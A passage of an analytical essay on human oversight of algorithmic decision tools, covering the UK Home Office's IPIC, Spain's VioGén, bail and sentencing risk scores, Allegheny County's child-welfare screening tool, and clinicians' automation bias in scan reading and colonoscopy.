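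In its 2024 notice, the ICO accepted the Home Office's account of IPIC, including its statement that the tool makes no automated decisions and does no profiling. But the ICO was deciding whether the Home Office could keep parts of the documents secret under freedom-of-information law, and it did not test how caseworkers use the tool. Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025) records that on 18 August 2025 the group asked the ICO to consider IPIC under data protection law, along with a second tool used to review the electronic monitoring of migrants. Computer Weekly describes a 94-page legal submission and says that the Home Office could be banned from using the tools unlawfully. The ICO does not appear to have published a ruling yet.

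If the ICO applies the test of meaningful human involvement that it used for recruiters, the right to reject a recommendation will not be enough to meet it. The ICO will have to find out whether caseworkers consider the recommendations before accepting them, which the manuals cannot show.

### What the logs could settle

Both governments have resisted outside scrutiny. Spain has refused to make VioGén available for an outside audit, and Eticas says its offer to do one confidentially and for free did not lead to an audit. The Home Office argues that people could use details of IPIC's rules to avoid immigration enforcement. That may justify keeping the rules from the public, but not from a regulator. The ICO read the redacted parts of the manuals for its 2024 decision without publishing them, and it could examine the logs in the same way.

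With VioGén's logs, a regulator could compare officers at the same station. If each woman sees whichever officer is on duty, officers should on average get similar cases. Suppose one officer raises 2% of scores and another raises 12%. The regulator could compare later attacks on all the women each officer saw, including those whose scores the officer left unchanged. Fewer attacks among the second officer's cases would suggest that the extra protection helped. The second officer might also be a better interviewer, so the regulator would need to compare many officers and check how they filled in the form. Repeat attacks would be a more useful measure than homicides, which are too rare.

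The logs could also show whether officers raise fewer scores on busy days. If they do, and women's answers on the form are similar to those on other days, the lower rate probably reflects a lack of time rather than a better tool. That would give the ministry a reason to assign more officers, which another warning about automation bias would not.

The ICO could first check how long staff spend on each IPIC recommendation and whether they open the person's records before accepting it. If staff accepted hundreds of recommendations within seconds and without opening the records, that would be strong evidence that nobody had considered those cases. A long time on the screen would be weaker evidence that someone had considered the case, since the caseworker may have been interrupted. The ICO could also count how many accepted recommendations staff later declined to enter in the casework system,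 which would show whether that second step works as a check.

To find out whether the recommendations were appropriate, experienced caseworkers would have to review a random sample of accepted and rejected cases without seeing IPIC's recommendation or their colleague's decision. The Home Office already checks a random sample of data from the tool's rules each year and could extend this check to staff decisions. Placing recommendations known to be wrong among real ones would test staff more directly, provided that nobody acted on the wrong ones.

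The Home Office could also test the explanation rule by suspending it for a randomly chosen half of caseworkers. If those caseworkers rejected more recommendations and the experienced reviewers agreed with the additional rejections, the rule had been suppressing justified objections. If the reviewers mostly disagreed, it had been preventing careless ones.

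## American judges and child-welfare screeners: whether overrides improve decisions

Spanish police reportedly leave VioGén's score unchanged in 95% of cases, so researchers have few overrides to examine. American judges override more often. In one large city, bail judges departed from an algorithm's recommendation in 18% of cases, and about nine in ten of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done. Screeners on a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, who could also override a risk score, seem to have used that discretion better.

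### Risk scores at bail hearings

Soon after an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The law presumes the defendant innocent, so the judge mainly considers whether the person will miss a court date or commit a new crime. Many courts give the judge a score that estimates these risks. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 estimate that more than 60% of Americans live in places that use such tools. Most of the tools rely on conventional statistics, not machine learning, according to the research review *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026).

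*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic city. Judges received a report that scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and on the risk of a new arrest. The algorithm recommended jail only for defendants with the highest score for a new arrest, who made up about 16% of cases. Judges could disregard the recommendation for any reason.

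The judges overrode 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain. They often disagreed with it about who was dangerous, rather than simply being harsher or more lenient. They usually decided from the report alone, before a video hearing that generally lasted less than five minutes.

### Comparing a judge with the algorithm

Two problems make these overrides hard to assess. A strict judge may see less misconduct because they release fewer people, even if they are no better at choosing whom to release. And if a judge jails someone the algorithm would have released, nobody finds out whether that person would have come back to court.

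Angelova and colleagues deal with the first problem by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

effect of discretion = misconduct among the people the judge released − misconduct among the people the algorithm would have released

Here "misconduct" means missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ends. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, those defendants are compared with the 80% who have the lowest scores. A judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does, but wants to release fewer, gets a result of zero. A positive result means the judge picked worse than the algorithm.

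The second problem is harder, because the algorithm's 80% will include some people whom the judge jailed. The researchers relied on the court's rota, which assigns cases more or less by chance, so all the judges see similar defendants. Suppose one judge releases 80% of a group and 12% of those released commit misconduct, while another releases 90% of a similar group and 13% do. If the trend continues in a straight line, misconduct would reach 14% if a judge released everyone, including the people whom these two judges jailed. The researchers fitted such a line across all 62 judges and repeated the exercise for different score cutoffs, which gave them a rough estimate of how the algorithm would have done at any release rate.

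Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the judges' choices raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, which they estimate at about 300 additional offences a year. They report the same 90% figure in the version that the Review of Economic Studies published in 2025.

About 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing defendants at random. Random release would lead to misconduct at the average rate for all defendants, an estimated 14.7%, but the rate among the people the judges released was 15.9%. Releasing everyone would still have led to more misconduct in total. The judges released 83 of every 100 defendants, of whom about 13 committed misconduct. Releasing all 100 would have led to about 15 cases, with 17 more people at home awaiting trial.

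These results depend on extending the line to people no judge released. Without assumptions about the jailed defendants, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. The estimate is less uncertain than that range suggests, because some judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so the line did not have to extend far. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge, and made the assumption about everyone else that most favoured the judges, at least 87% still did worse.

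A judge might also have had a poor result because they were pursuing something other than low misconduct, although the law in this city allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis for violent arrests alone, for missed court dates alone and with each type of misconduct weighted by its cost to society, and got similar results. The analysis still relies on arrests, which are not the same as crimes. If police watch some neighbourhoods more closely, that will affect both the algorithm and the measure of the judges' success.

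### What the better judges did differently

The better and weaker judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates, at similar scores and for defendants with similar records. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. No other characteristic made a significant difference, including years of experience, gender, race, political party and having a law degree.

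Angelova and colleagues think the two groups performed differently because of how they used information that the algorithm ignored. The report on each defendant included an address, the details of the charge and any concerns noted by pretrial staff. Weaker judges were more likely than better ones to jail people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were also more likely to release people about whom staff had noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a victim, although such factors did predict misconduct.

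Weaker judges also released fewer defendants after handling the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Their release rates fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while those of the better judges hardly changed. The judge had usually not been the one who released that person, and the case gave almost no information about the next defendant. Across all judges, release rates fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than one point for white defendants, a change that was not statistically significant. To someone reading a log of the decisions, the additional detentions would look like independent judgement.

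The two groups also set different conditions. For defendants with the same score, weaker judges were about 10 percentage points more likely to demand money bail, though the report had no information on what the defendant could afford. Better judges were about 13 percentage points more likely to order supervision and 9 points more likely to set drug or alcohol conditions. Supervision and treatment may themselves prevent misconduct, so some of the better judges' advantage could come from helping the people they released rather than from predicting who was safe to release.

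The estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify the successful 10% with confidence, so the researchers grouped judges by how likely each was to do worse than the algorithm and compared the groups. But judges' performance on the earlier half of their cases predicted their performance on the later half fairly well, so the differences between judges were not just luck.

### Who gains when judges depart from the score

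Sentencing is a harder case, because a judge may legitimately care about more than the risk of a new crime. Virginia has used a risk score since 2002 for people convicted of drug, theft and fraud offences. The state wanted to keep the 25% with the lowest risk out of prison or jail, or at least give them shorter terms. If a defendant scores below the cutoff, someone ticks the "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" box on the judge's form.

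*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that the score changed sentences but produced no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration. An earlier version (2019) reported that fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion received it. Defendants just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those just above it, so the recommendation did affect sentencing.

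The departures followed a pattern. In their *Online Appendix* (2023), Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants who had the same judge, the same risk score and the same recommended sentence under the state's guidelines.

| Defendant | Difference in sentence length |
|---|---|
| Under 23 | 23% shorter |
| Female | 12% shorter |
| Married | 8% shorter |
| Unemployed | 7% shorter |
| Black | 13% longer |

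Young people reoffend more often, so they get higher risk scores, and following those scores would mean treating them more harshly. Courts have traditionally treated them more leniently, because they consider a 19-year-old less to blame than a 40-year-old who commits the same crime. According to the 2019 version, if judges had always followed the score, young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points compared with older defendants, but it rose by only 4. These overrides were mistakes if the aim is to lock up the people most likely to reoffend, but many of them were right if a sentence should also reflect blame.

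The longer sentences for Black defendants are much harder to defend. The appendix controls for a second risk score that includes race, so a difference in measured risk does not explain the gap. Judges' discretion therefore protected one vulnerable group and probably harmed another, and a court that counted its overrides would have counted both kinds together. Judges are not solely responsible, because most convictions follow guilty pleas and prosecutors often negotiate the sentence.

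The benefit of following this score was also limited because its predictions were weak. Its area under the curve was 0.579, where 0.5 is chance, compared with at least 0.658 for VioGén. Stevenson and Doleac built a more sophisticated model, but it reached only 0.591. They attribute the low accuracy partly to how similar the defendants are, since the score applies only to people convicted of non-violent crimes.

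### A randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment

The studies in Virginia and the mid-Atlantic city had to reconstruct what would have happened without the tool or without the judge. A randomized trial can directly test what happens without the tool. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the Public Safety Assessment, a widely known pretrial tool that scores defendants on nine factors, helps judges make better decisions. The trial covered 1,891 cases and randomized whether the judge received the assessment.

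According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary of the results, judges who received the assessment followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but they made about as many mistakes as judges who did not receive it. They were no better at identifying who would reoffend, and no more likely to treat harmless people as dangerous. This was true for men and women and across racial groups. Judges who never saw the assessment would also have agreed with it in many cases, so the 70% does not measure the tool's influence.

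The trial was fairly small for the question it addressed. If the cases were split evenly and about 30% of defendants had the outcome in question, the margin of error on the difference would be roughly four percentage points. The trial could therefore have missed an effect as large as the 2.4 points in Angelova and colleagues' study. It makes a dramatic improvement unlikely, but it does not prove that the assessment has no effect.

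According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, a further analysis of the trial, published by Ben-Michael and colleagues in 2025, found that the assessment's recommendations would have led to more errors than judges made without it, mostly cash bail for people who did not need it. So algorithms do not always make better decisions than judges. Following the tool more closely would have helped most judges in the mid-Atlantic city, but in the trial it would probably have made decisions worse.

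### The Allegheny County hotline

Child-welfare screeners face a similar choice with even less time to collect evidence. When someone calls the hotline in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, to report that a child may be in danger, a screener decides whether to send an investigator. A missed case can leave a child with an abuser, but an unnecessary investigation frightens a family and can lead to the child's removal.

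The county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. It searches public records about the people in the household and produces a score from 1 to 20. In the first version, the score reflected the chance that the authorities would later remove the child from home or receive another report. The county investigated the highest-scoring cases by default, and a screener who disagreed needed a supervisor's approval. The screener also hears the caller's account, most of which the score cannot reflect.

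In the tool's early years, a technical fault caused it to miscalculate some inputs, so screeners unknowingly saw wrong scores for some families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the scores screeners saw. Screeners were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

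This resembles an unplanned test with seeded errors, in which someone places known wrong outputs among real ones. It has an advantage over most studies of overrides because the researchers knew which scores were wrong without waiting to see what happened to the children. But a score counted as wrong if it differed from what the tool should have shown, so the study does not show how often screeners caught scores that were calculated correctly but badly mistaken about a child.

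It also does not prove that the screeners noticed anything odd. A screener who never looked at the score but judged each call sensibly would also agree more often with correct scores than with wrong ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that decisions changed when the county introduced the tool, so screeners were not ignoring it altogether. Most likely, they gave the score some weight but did not let it decide the outcome. Families benefited either way, but a county that wanted to train people to spot faults would need to know whether screeners had noticed the wrong scores or had simply relied on their own judgment of each call.

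### Screeners and racial disparity

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) draws on four years of the county's screening decisions and interviews with staff. If screeners had followed the score alone, the share of Black children referred for investigation would have been 20 percentage points higher than the share of white children. Under the screeners' actual decisions, the gap was 9 points.

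Staff told the researchers that they looked at the whole situation and made allowances for the tool's limits. For example, a long record of contact with public agencies can raise a family's score even if the new allegation is trivial, but a screener who has heard the allegation can discount the record.

A smaller gap does not by itself prove good judgement. If screeners had followed the score in 45% of cases and tossed a coin in the rest, the gap would also have fallen from 20 points to 9. Coin tosses treat Black and white children alike but miss children in danger. The interviews are evidence against this explanation. So is the study of the faulty scores, because people who overrode at random would have rejected right and wrong scores equally often. But people's accounts of their own reasons are weak evidence, and Cheng and colleagues' results on accuracy were more mixed than their results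 on race.

The comparison is also hypothetical, since the county never intended the score to decide alone. Screeners and the tool together produce the decisions that affect families, and those decisions still left Black children more likely to be investigated. Whether the 9-point gap is too large depends on how much the need for protection differs between the groups, which nobody can measure directly.

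Both studies describe the tool's early years. Dedyaev (2026) reports in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* that the county has since introduced new versions and that outside researchers have repeatedly evaluated the tool. In January 2023 the Associated Press reported that the US Justice Department was looking into whether the tool discriminated against families with disabilities. Screeners who use a different version, or who have come to trust the score after years of use, may respond to a fault differently than screeners did in those early years.

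### Why the screeners look better than the judges

The difference may be partly because the screeners knew more, but that can explain only part of it. Screeners heard the caller and could look up a family's records themselves, so they still had access to the facts when the score was faulty. The bail judges mostly had a report that they read before a very short hearing. Yet the better and weaker judges read the same kind of report. The weaker judges used it less well, and their extra information made their decisions worse.

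Feedback may matter more. A bail judge who jails someone never learns whether it was necessary, and a judge on a rota may not hear how the people they released behaved. This would explain why experience on the bench made no difference. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that members of the public predicted reoffending fairly well in a laboratory experiment where they learned after each answer whether they were right, and considerably worse in studies without this feedback. The screeners' feedback was only partly better. An investigation can show whether a report was justified, but screeners who turn a call away may hear nothing more unless someone calls again.

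Another difference is that screeners needed a supervisor's agreement to reject the highest scores, while a bail judge can override alone. A second opinion might have stopped some careless overrides, but neither Allegheny study compared decisions with and without one. The judges did have some help from pretrial staff, who could recommend an override if their own supervisor approved. Staff did so in about 8% of cases, nearly always in favour of detention. The aggravating factors that staff noted were useful predictors, and the weaker judges gave them too little weight.

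The errors differed too. A software fault can produce a score that plainly does not fit the family's file, such as a low score for parents with several earlier investigations. When a working tool underestimates a defendant's risk, the file may contain nothing unusual. People who catch the first kind of error may not catch the second.

Much of the contrast, however, comes from what each study counted as success.

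| Overseers | What counted as a better decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bail judges | Less misconduct at the same release rate | About 10% of judges beat the algorithm |
| Bail judges | A smaller racial gap in release among equally risky defendants | About a third beat the algorithm |
| Judges in the randomised trial | Fewer errors about who would reoffend | No significant difference with the tool |
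| Screeners, faulty scores | Following wrong scores less often than right ones | They did |
| Screeners, race | A smaller racial gap than the score alone would produce | 9 points instead of 20 |

The first two rows describe the same judges and the same overrides, but the share of judges who did better than the algorithm roughly triples when the measure is racial fairness instead of accuracy. Cheng and colleagues might have reached a more favourable conclusion about the bail judges, and the screeners might have looked worse if Angelova and colleagues had assessed them by what later happened to the children. The evidence therefore does not establish that screeners are better overseers than judges, though it does show that some people can improve on a tool and that many do not, even when they feel free to disagree with it.

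### Rules that reward overriding

Good and bad overseers can have the same override rate, as in the earlier example of the random and discerning overseers. The better and weaker judges in the mid-Atlantic city also had the same rate. If a regulator had set a minimum override rate there to prevent rubber-stamping, both groups would have passed or both would have failed.

A minimum override rate could also do harm. If the court told its judges to override at least a quarter of recommendations, a typical judge would have to disagree more often. The easiest reasons to find would be the ones that already misled the weaker judges, such as an out-of-state address or last week's murder. Some defendants would go to jail so that the court could demonstrate human involvement. The rule would increase false overrides without necessarily raising the detection rate.

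Override rates also change for reasons unrelated to the tool's mistakes. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) studied caseworkers in St. Louis who assign homeless households to emergency shelters or to scarcer transitional housing. The researchers inferred the usual assignment rule from past decisions and looked at when caseworkers departed from it. Departures towards a type of housing were more common when places in it had just opened up, and they peaked on Mondays and early in the financial year. A regulator comparing override rates from two different months could therefore mistake the effect of new vacancies for an improvement in vigilance.

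Outside pressure can also lower the override rate without improving results. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Misconduct hardly changed, and the judges returned to their earlier behavior soon after the vote.

Forbidding overrides would be a mistake as well. It would have prevented some judges from improving on the algorithm, and it would have left families in Allegheny County exposed to a software fault. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac's simulations suggest that strictly following the algorithm would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for young defendants. Legislators could accept that trade-off, but they should do so openly and not leave the choice to the way a risk score assigns points.

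A duty to measure, as suggested earlier for the AI Act, would be better if someone chooses the standard of success in advance. Where cases are assigned by chance, as they were in the bail court, a deployer can do much of the measuring with records it already has. Angelova and colleagues needed nearly 38,000 cases and still could not reliably grade individual judges, so a small court or agency would have to pool its data with others or test whether its overseers catch known errors. Even the large city could use such figures only to judge its oversight system as a whole, not to decide which judges to trust with an override.

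## Clinicians reading scans with AI advice

Doctors can often find out more easily than bail judges whether a decision was right, because a surgeon may later see a torn ligament or a pathologist can examine the tissue. Researchers can therefore measure how often clinicians catch a system's mistakes. In several experiments, wrong advice led clinicians to miss things they would have noticed alone. Yet a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women found no increase in missed cancers when AI took over part of breast screening.

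The AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an independent body must assess under EU law before sale. This includes many diagnostic tools. The clinician who reads the scan and signs the report usually oversees the AI. *Beyond Automation*, an article on medical responsibility, warns that automation bias can turn this clinician into a "procedural confirmer of machine output".

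### Forty clinicians and 200 knees

Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, cites a 2023 study by Wang and colleagues that attributed 45.5% of the errors clinicians made with AI to automation bias. Bauer treats this as the kind of failure that Article 14 anticipates but cannot prevent. The figure is correct, but AI also made the clinicians in that study much more accurate.

Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals looked for a torn anterior cruciate ligament, a common knee injury, on 200 MRI scans. Each clinician read all the scans twice, once with AI advice and once without, with a two-week break between. The researchers chose at random which reading came first. They took the correct diagnosis from surgery or, for patients who had no operation, from a panel of three senior specialists. The AI was wrong on about 9% of the scans, and none of these errors were planted.

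For each of the 8,000 pairs of readings, the researchers knew whether the AI was right, whether the clinician was right alone and whether the clinician was right with the AI.

| AI | Clinician alone | Clinician with AI | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 79.9% |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 10.4% |
| Right | Right or wrong | Wrong | 0.6% |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 5.3% |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 1.7% |
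| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0.8% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 1.3% |

The researchers counted a case as automation bias if the clinician was right without AI but wrong after seeing incorrect AI advice. This happened 132 times, accounting for 45.5% of the 290 errors clinicians made with AI.

Without AI, the clinicians made about 1,020 errors, and the AI eliminated roughly seven in ten. If it had corrected more of their mistakes, automation bias would have accounted for a larger share of the errors made with AI, even if the AI had misled clinicians no more often. A regulator would learn more from the chance that wrong advice misleads a clinician who would otherwise have been right, which was about 24% (1.7 out of 7.0).

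Even 24% is probably too high, because people who read a difficult scan twice sometimes change their minds anyway. In about 64 cases (0.8%), clinicians went from wrong to right although the AI was wrong, and its advice is unlikely to have caused those changes. Subtracting these from the 132 leaves a net loss of about 68 correct readings. On the scans the AI got wrong, clinicians' accuracy fell from about 77% to 67%.

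The clinicians therefore had a detection rate of 67%, and they wrongly overrode only about 0.7% of the AI's correct advice. The first rate was about 100 times the second, far above the ratio of about ten needed to reduce errors when an AI is wrong 9% of the time. Together, the clinicians and the AI were right in 96.4% of cases, compared with 87.2% for the clinicians alone and about 91% for the AI alone. The study is an exception to In-Mind's finding that people and AI together rarely do better than the AI alone.

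| Clinicians | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with AI | Errors corrected per person | Times misled per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports medicine experts | 96.5% | 98.2% | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| Sports medicine trainees | 89.8% | 96.2% | 15.7 | 3.1 |
| Other orthopaedic doctors | 79.0% | 95.5% | 36.1 | 4.5 |

Wrong advice misled the doctors without sports medicine training most often, but they also gained the most from the tool. A hospital that withheld it from them to prevent automation bias would lose eight corrections for every case in which it kept a doctor from being misled.

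The researchers had shown the AI's confidence next to each diagnosis, used colour to flag low confidence and warned the clinicians not to rely on low-confidence advice. When the AI's confidence was only 25%, the clinicians still did worse with it than without it. The researchers interviewed 20 of the clinicians afterwards, and all 20 denied that the AI had misled them. Their accounts of their own reliance on the AI were unreliable, as were those of the recruiters and bankers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment.

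The researchers proposed hiding the advice whenever it was more likely to mislead clinicians than to correct them, which would have affected 16 of the 200 scans. They estimated that this would prevent 42% of the cases in which the advice misled clinicians and lose only 3% of the corrections. Total errors would fall by less than 9%, from 290 to 265. They calculated these figures from existing readings, so the proposal still needs testing on new scans.

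### When researchers choose the errors

A system's own errors may be too few, or too easy to spot, for a good test. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues made up the advice instead. They asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into BI-RADS categories, a standard scale for breast findings that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a category for each. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

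| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years' experience, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, which published the study. Experience helped, but even these radiologists misread more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms.

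The results look far worse than those for knees, but the two studies are hard to compare. Choosing an exact category leaves more room for disagreement than deciding whether a ligament is torn, and a wrong category does not always mean a missed cancer. The radiologists also had a suggestion for every mammogram, so nobody knows how many of the 12 they would have got right alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the experiment measured responses to supposed AI advice, not to a tool in use. Seeing ten correct suggestions first may have made the radiologists unusually trusting, although the 30% error rate afterwards gave them plenty of reason for suspicion.

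*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) compared readings with and without AI advice. Ten readers from England's breast screening service, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI, then read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. The AI's errors were real, but the researchers deliberately chose many cases with errors. The AI had missed a cancer in 14 and raised a false alarm in another 14.

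On the cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI. On its false alarms, they correctly cleared 39% of cases with the AI, up from 21% alone. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one healthy woman's mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when working alone. Only two did so with the AI, even though it had marked three areas. It scored those areas 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, which may have reassured the readers.

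Both changes could mean that readers had become less willing to recall anyone for further tests. The reading without AI always came first, so the researchers cannot rule out that this would have happened anyway. Another possible explanation is that a false alarm gives readers something to examine, but nothing on the screen prompts them to question a cancer the AI has missed. Eye-tracking offers modest support for this second explanation. On the cancers that the AI had missed, readers fixed their gaze on 0.44 points per second with the AI and 0.47 without it, a small difference compared with the fall in sensitivity.

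False alarms can also do harm. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, tested nine radiologists on 20 brain scans, half of which contained a false alarm, and found that these alarms influenced the least experienced readers most. Taib's team recommends that vendors focus on reducing missed cancers without adding prompts, because readers spent 34 seconds on cases with four or more prompts and 25 seconds on cases with none. That may require a better algorithm, since making an existing one more sensitive usually produces more prompts.

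An experiment in Milan tested whether it helps for overseers to form their own view before seeing the AI's advice. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, Pesapane and colleagues altered 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category and showed them to six radiologists. When the radiologists saw the advice first, they followed it in 65 of 180 altered cases (36%). When they read the mammogram first, they still switched from a correct reading to the wrong advice in 61 of 180 (34%). Reading the mammogram first made little difference, but a record of that first reading would let a hospital see when a doctor had switched.

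Both figures fell to about 17%–18% when the radiologists saw heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI. But they always used the heatmaps in their last session, after two earlier ones. The researchers had also altered only the AI's recommendation, while the software drew the heatmaps from its real analysis, so a heatmap may sometimes have contradicted the false advice. When an AI makes a genuine mistake, its heatmap may well be consistent with that mistake.

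### Doctors' performance with the AI switched off

An overseer who checks only the areas the AI flags cannot find what it misses, so doctors who use AI every day need to stay able to search for themselves. Colonoscopy is a good place to study this skill. Doctors search the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and the share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one is an established measure of quality.

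*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on or off. The researchers compared examinations without AI in the three months before and after the tool's introduction, leaving out the first 100 at each centre while doctors got used to it. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

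| Period | Examinations | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI's introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Doctors did not find fewer advanced adenomas per examination, but these were too rare to support a firm conclusion.

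The study was observational, and the AI was not the only thing that changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that doctors might have been more tired or had less time. He also doubted that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. The patients may also have differed between the two periods, and the researchers could not fully adjust for this because they did not know why 37% of them had come for a colonoscopy.

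Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of examinations than before they had it, though the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that reliance on AI may also have lowered detection in the comparison groups of earlier trials, making AI look better than it was. But the same three percentages could have appeared if busier doctors or healthier patients had lowered detection in both groups and the AI had offset part of the drop. Data from Polish centres that went through the same suspension without introducing AI would help separate these explanations.

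A larger Norwegian study found no lasting loss in detection. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The seven less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of examinations before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after its removal. For the six experienced doctors, the figures were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. Neither group's detection rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before.

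Both studies may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. If AI changes how carefully doctors search, the effect may fade once they stop using it, but that would not help a hospital that keeps using it. The Norwegian study could also have missed a loss among the less experienced doctors, who would normally have improved in the well over a year between the first and final phases. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that training with AI improved the quality of doctors' later colonoscopies, but the study assessed only six doctors.

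In a letter responding to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguish automation bias from "skill reallocation", in which clinicians practise a task less because a tool does it reliably. They consider skill reallocation safe if hospitals preserve the skills needed when the tool fails. They recommend measuring performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling regular work with the AI off. Measuring both is a good idea whatever caused the Polish result. But regular practice without AI may not be enough to preserve skills, because the Polish doctors did nearly half of their later examinations without it. In their published reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called their findings hypothesis-generating and asked for better trials.

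### One reader or two in Sweden

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, as Lund University explains, software gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read the lower-risk mammograms and two read the higher-risk ones. The software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists.

Nordic Life Science's *AI: Fewer missed cancer cases in breast cancer screening* reports that using AI scores to decide which mammograms get a second reader reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%. If workload means the number of readings, about 88% of mammograms must have been read by one radiologist instead of two, since halving the readings for 88% of cases cuts the total by 44%. This saves radiologists' time but could compound the AI's mistakes, because a low score on a scan that shows cancer removes the second reader and may reassure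 the first.

To find out whether this happened, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. They counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next screening, or within two years. The screening missed some of these cancers, and others grew afterwards. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

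HealthDay (2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 without. This met the trial's test for non-inferiority, meaning the researchers could rule out AI-supported screening being worse by more than a margin they had set in advance. The rates correspond to about 82 cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance, although the news site ecancer said that AI reduced the rate by 12%.

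AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers than standard reading. The medical reference service epocrates reports that both methods had a specificity of 98.5%, so the extra detections did not bring more false alarms. Sensitivity was 73.8% with standard reading and significantly higher with AI. If sensitivity means the share of each group's cancers that screening found, the published figures imply that screening found about 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women with standard reading and 6.4 with AI, which would put sensitivity with AI at about 80%.

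The 1.4 additional cancers found per 1,000 women far exceed the drop of 0.2 in interval cancers, so most of them would probably not have appeared before the next screening. Finding a cancer early can make treatment easier, but some slow-growing cancers would never have harmed the woman, and treating them doesn't benefit her. Longer follow-up can show how many of the additional cancers were worth finding.

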